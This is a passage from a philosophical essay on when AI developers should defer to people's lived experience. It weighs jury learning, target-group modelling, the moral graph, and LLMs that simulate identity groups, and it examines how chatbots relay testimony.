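Fleisig and colleagues make part of this choice automatic. They argue that the people a comment may demean are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, because it affects them most and they probably have the most relevant experience. One part of their program predicts which group a comment targets. The other predicts how a given rater would score the comment, using a short description of the rater with details such as age, race, religion and whether anyone has targeted them with toxic comments. Together, they estimate how members of the targeted group would score the comment.

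For example, *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) audits how Western and Indian language models judge prejudice against disabled people. One of its survey questions is about the comment "Life is not worth living if you can't walk." Many raters might read this as sympathy, and some might agree with it, as most of the emergency care staff who imagined a spinal cord injury apparently would. Ideally, the program would recognise that the comment is about people who can't walk and estimate how they would score it instead.

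On the same ratings that Gordon and colleagues used, the estimates of the targeted group's average score were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. But the program often misidentified the group. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, its list of targeted groups was exactly right for 58 and partly right for another 23. For the other 19, the estimates would have been for the wrong groups.

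Fleisig and colleagues admit that the method is harder to apply when a comment sets one group against another. Suppose Peter had posted that the women in his house kept accusing decent men of sexism. Depending on the facts, he might be demeaning the women or reporting an injustice to the men. Choosing which group to consult would partly determine the answer in advance.

The program also predicts how much members of the targeted group will disagree. This is useful because, according to Pearlman and Williams, the duty to defer to any one speaker ends when equally trustworthy speakers disagree. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sending comments likely to divide the group to human moderators. They want developers to use the predictions to find out whom to ask, not to avoid asking.

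### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to collect moral advice rather than ratings of offensiveness. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics, and asked them what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question. In one of the three questions, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what to do.

A chatbot interviews each participant and turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when making a particular kind of choice. If someone begins with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices that person has made. A language model then writes stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and participants say whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph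 has 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers rank the values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Each arrow points from one value to another that people judged wiser, and it counts for more if the value it comes from has a lot of support. If some people judge value A wiser than value B, and others judge value D wiser than A, D benefits from both judgements, even though nobody compared it with B. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then asking the people recommended the same question.

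About 89 per cent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. The result most relevant to deference comes from 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people's judgements came in, the value these participants gave most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is one value on one question. The value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22 per cent), which produced 20 different values in total.

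The participants who agreed read a story about a fictional person and judged for themselves whether the change was an improvement, rather than deferring to these women. They could therefore keep the value even if the women later dropped it. This avoids the objection that deference leaves people without understanding. But a value gets an arrow only if a majority can see its merits once a story explains them. If most of the participants were like Peter, these women's insight would never enter the graph. One language model wrote all the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how easily a convincing story can sway people. They also left training a model on the graph for later, so these results don't show how that model would behave.

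### Testing the methods against the conditions for deference

A hearer has good reason to defer when the speaker has relevant experience, that experience bears on the claim, independent speakers agree, and nothing undermines the testimony. The three methods meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Jury learning | Target-group modelling | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | The developer chooses jurors, usually by group | The program infers it from membership of the targeted group | Nobody has to have it |
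| No defeaters | The developer can inspect a juror's background and past ratings | The program flags disagreement but doesn't assess individuals | Participants can reject a value they find unwise |
| Independent speakers | One model predicts every juror | One model predicts every member of the group | One model interviews everyone and writes the stories |
| Right kind of claim | How toxic a comment is | How offensive a comment is to the people it targets | What an adviser should pay attention to |

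All three methods are weak on independence. When the jury model knows little about one juror, it relies partly on scores given by similar people, so a mistake about Black women could affect its predictions for every Black woman on the jury. Gordon and colleagues say that taking the median protects against mistakes about a few jurors but is less effective when the model is wrong about most of them. Ten predicted objections are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent complaints.

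The methods also differ in the claims they collect. Members of a targeted group have a lot of authority about how much a comment hurts them, but less about whether a platform should remove it. Each value in the moral graph is a claim about what an adviser should do, and experience usually helps least with claims of that kind. But someone who has asked for advice about an abortion knows what it is like to receive such advice. Her view of good advice may be more like the wheelchair user's view of a steep slope, which more or less determines what the designer should do.

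### Models that stand in for people

A cheaper method is to tell a language model to answer as if it belonged to the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They asked members of each group questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, and asked people outside the group to answer as if they belonged to it. Then they measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

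The models' answers about what it is like to be non-binary were reliably closer to the imitations in 16 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 18 for people with impaired vision and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models resemble the imitations because writers rarely mention their own identity, so text that names a group is often by somebody outside it. The result for White people fits this explanation, since White Americans seldom remark on being White.

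The models' answers also varied less than people's did. In a hundred answers, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions on a question. When the models answered as non-binary people, their answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while a real participant said he uses both "he" and "they". When the researchers raised the setting that makes answers more random, GPT-4's answers started to become nonsensical before they were as varied as people's. So if the café owner consulted a hundred simulated customers, she might get the same opinion from all of them and not find out that a real customer loved the mermaid.

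The models did not misportray groups in this way when they rated or rewrote short texts, tasks in which identity made little difference to anyone's answers. The models are also several generations old, but Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models the same way. The resemblance that Chlapanis and colleagues found among newer models fits this prediction, although they didn't test simulated identities.

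Identity can matter a great deal to ratings of other texts. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 comments that were ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 that weren't. They asked 130 disabled people to rate some of them from 1 to 10. Disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average toxicity score of 7.07, while three commercial programs for detecting toxic comments averaged 2.46. Three of the four chatbots tested also gave lower toxicity scores than disabled people did. But GPT-4, Claude and Llama rated the comments as more ableist than disabled people did, especially the comments that weren't ableist. Another 40 disabled people reviewed the chatbots' explanations. They liked that the chatbots recognised common insults, but found the explanations generic, clinical and judgemental.

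Some of the gap may have nothing to do with experience. The researchers gave the human raters definitions of toxicity and ableism, but deliberately didn't give them to the chatbots. About 65 per cent of the ableist comments were unintentional, such as praise for being brave enough to live with a disability. A program that checks for rudeness will miss these, as a well-meaning person may. The researchers also found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained of ableism. Such comments are a good test of whether a program detects what disabled people object to, but not of how often the two would disagree over ordinary remarks.

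### Experience and identity

If a developer puts a Black woman on a jury because of her race and gender, she might object that he is assuming he knows what she thinks. Gordon and colleagues reply that they model individuals so that no group appears to have a single opinion. Their figures support this. The model's average error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 when it knew only which groups raters belonged to, and to 0.61 when it also knew who each rater was. Group membership therefore explained only a small part of how people differed. Still, developers will usually choose jurors by group, and a woman chosen this way as the only Black juror has the same complaint as the only Black student in a seminar.

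When Fleisig and colleagues trained models on single facts about raters, the most useful fact was whether a rater thought toxic comments were a problem. Race came next, and having personally seen toxic content was less useful than either. This is awkward for the view that experience explains the ratings, because a rater can get an opinion from a newspaper as well as from experience. A model may therefore predict what a rater will say without giving anyone a reason to think that she is right.

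Jones's account ties trust to the particular speaker, which suggests a better way to choose raters. A developer who wants good advice about pregnancy sickness could recruit people who have been severely sick while pregnant, rather than women in general. This gives raters less reason to feel stereotyped, but it requires them to disclose more about themselves. Many people wouldn't want to tell a company that they have had an abortion or been tortured. Fleisig and colleagues also note that in some countries, members of a persecuted group could be in danger just for identifying themselves.

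A newer paper, *Beyond Majority Voting*, groups raters by how much they agree with each other, so developers don't have to guess raters' opinions from their identity. But people may agree because they share an experience or because they share a prejudice, and agreement alone doesn't show which.

In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for using lived experience throughout the design and testing of AI systems. It covers people's sense of self, their health, their social and cultural identity, and how they learn. They warn against treating it as a checklist and want it to complement data about users' behaviour. For a healthcare chatbot, they count both the patient and the care provider as users, and they stress what health practitioners learn over years of handling emotional situations.

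This conflates the two senses of experience that McGrath distinguished. A therapist has experience at helping people in despair and may know better which replies usually help. A patient has the experience of despair and knows what it is like to send a desperate message at night and get a list of phone numbers back. A developer should ask them about different things and shouldn't assume that one can replace the other.

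### When a system passes on testimony

Suppose the developer gets all this right, and the chatbot tells the café owner that many non-binary people find signs like hers demeaning. If she believes it, it is unclear whose word she is taking, because the answer blends what many people wrote with what raters preferred. Unlike the customer, none of these people has assured her of anything. Unless the chatbot has reliable records, it can't tell her how many people objected or how the developer found them. If the people who objected all changed their minds, the chatbot might keep repeating their old view until somebody retrained it.

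Testimony also becomes weaker evidence when a chatbot relays it. Suppose the chatbot reports the verdict of a person like the customer correctly nine times in ten and reverses it the other time. It will call the sign harmful with probability 0.74 if the sign is harmful and 0.26 if it isn't, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for the customer. Its warning raises the owner's confidence that the sign is harmful from 0.05 to 0.13, while the customer's own complaint would have raised it to 0.17. The warning is still useful. But if the chatbot learned from the ten raters to praise the mermaid whether or not it is harmful, its answer provides no evidence, and the owner can't tell this from reading it.

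Even so, relayed testimony can be useful. If the owner asks a chatbot what people have said about such signs, the customer doesn't have to explain it to her. But she might use the answer against the customer. If the answer is that most non-binary people don't mind such signs, and the customer says that this one hurts, she should believe the customer about the hurt. The chatbot's summary may still help her decide whether the sign demeans non-binary people in general.

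A chatbot's answer would be easier to assess if users could see where it came from. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the moral graph so that anyone can trace a highly ranked value back to what participants said. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it. They also warn that a platform might blame a jury for decisions that remain the platform's responsibility. If users learned that advice about abortion reflected the most common answer in 60 conversations, and that 78 per cent of those conversations produced other answers, they would know roughly how much to rely on it.

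Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Klingefjord and colleagues quote one for Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in 2023. The rule favours the response that "least gives the impression of medical authority or expertise". A chatbot that follows it shouldn't pose as a doctor, but the rule doesn't mention posing as a patient. In the same year, Anthropic tried drawing up rules from statements that members of the public had voted on. Klingefjord and colleagues report that popular statements included that the AI should actively address historical injustices and that it should "remain unbiased and state only proven facts". Neither statement specifies whose account of an injustice the AI should accept. Taken literally, the demand for proven facts would even prevent a chatbot from telling the owner that her sign is demeaning, because the only evidence is what people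 like the customer say.
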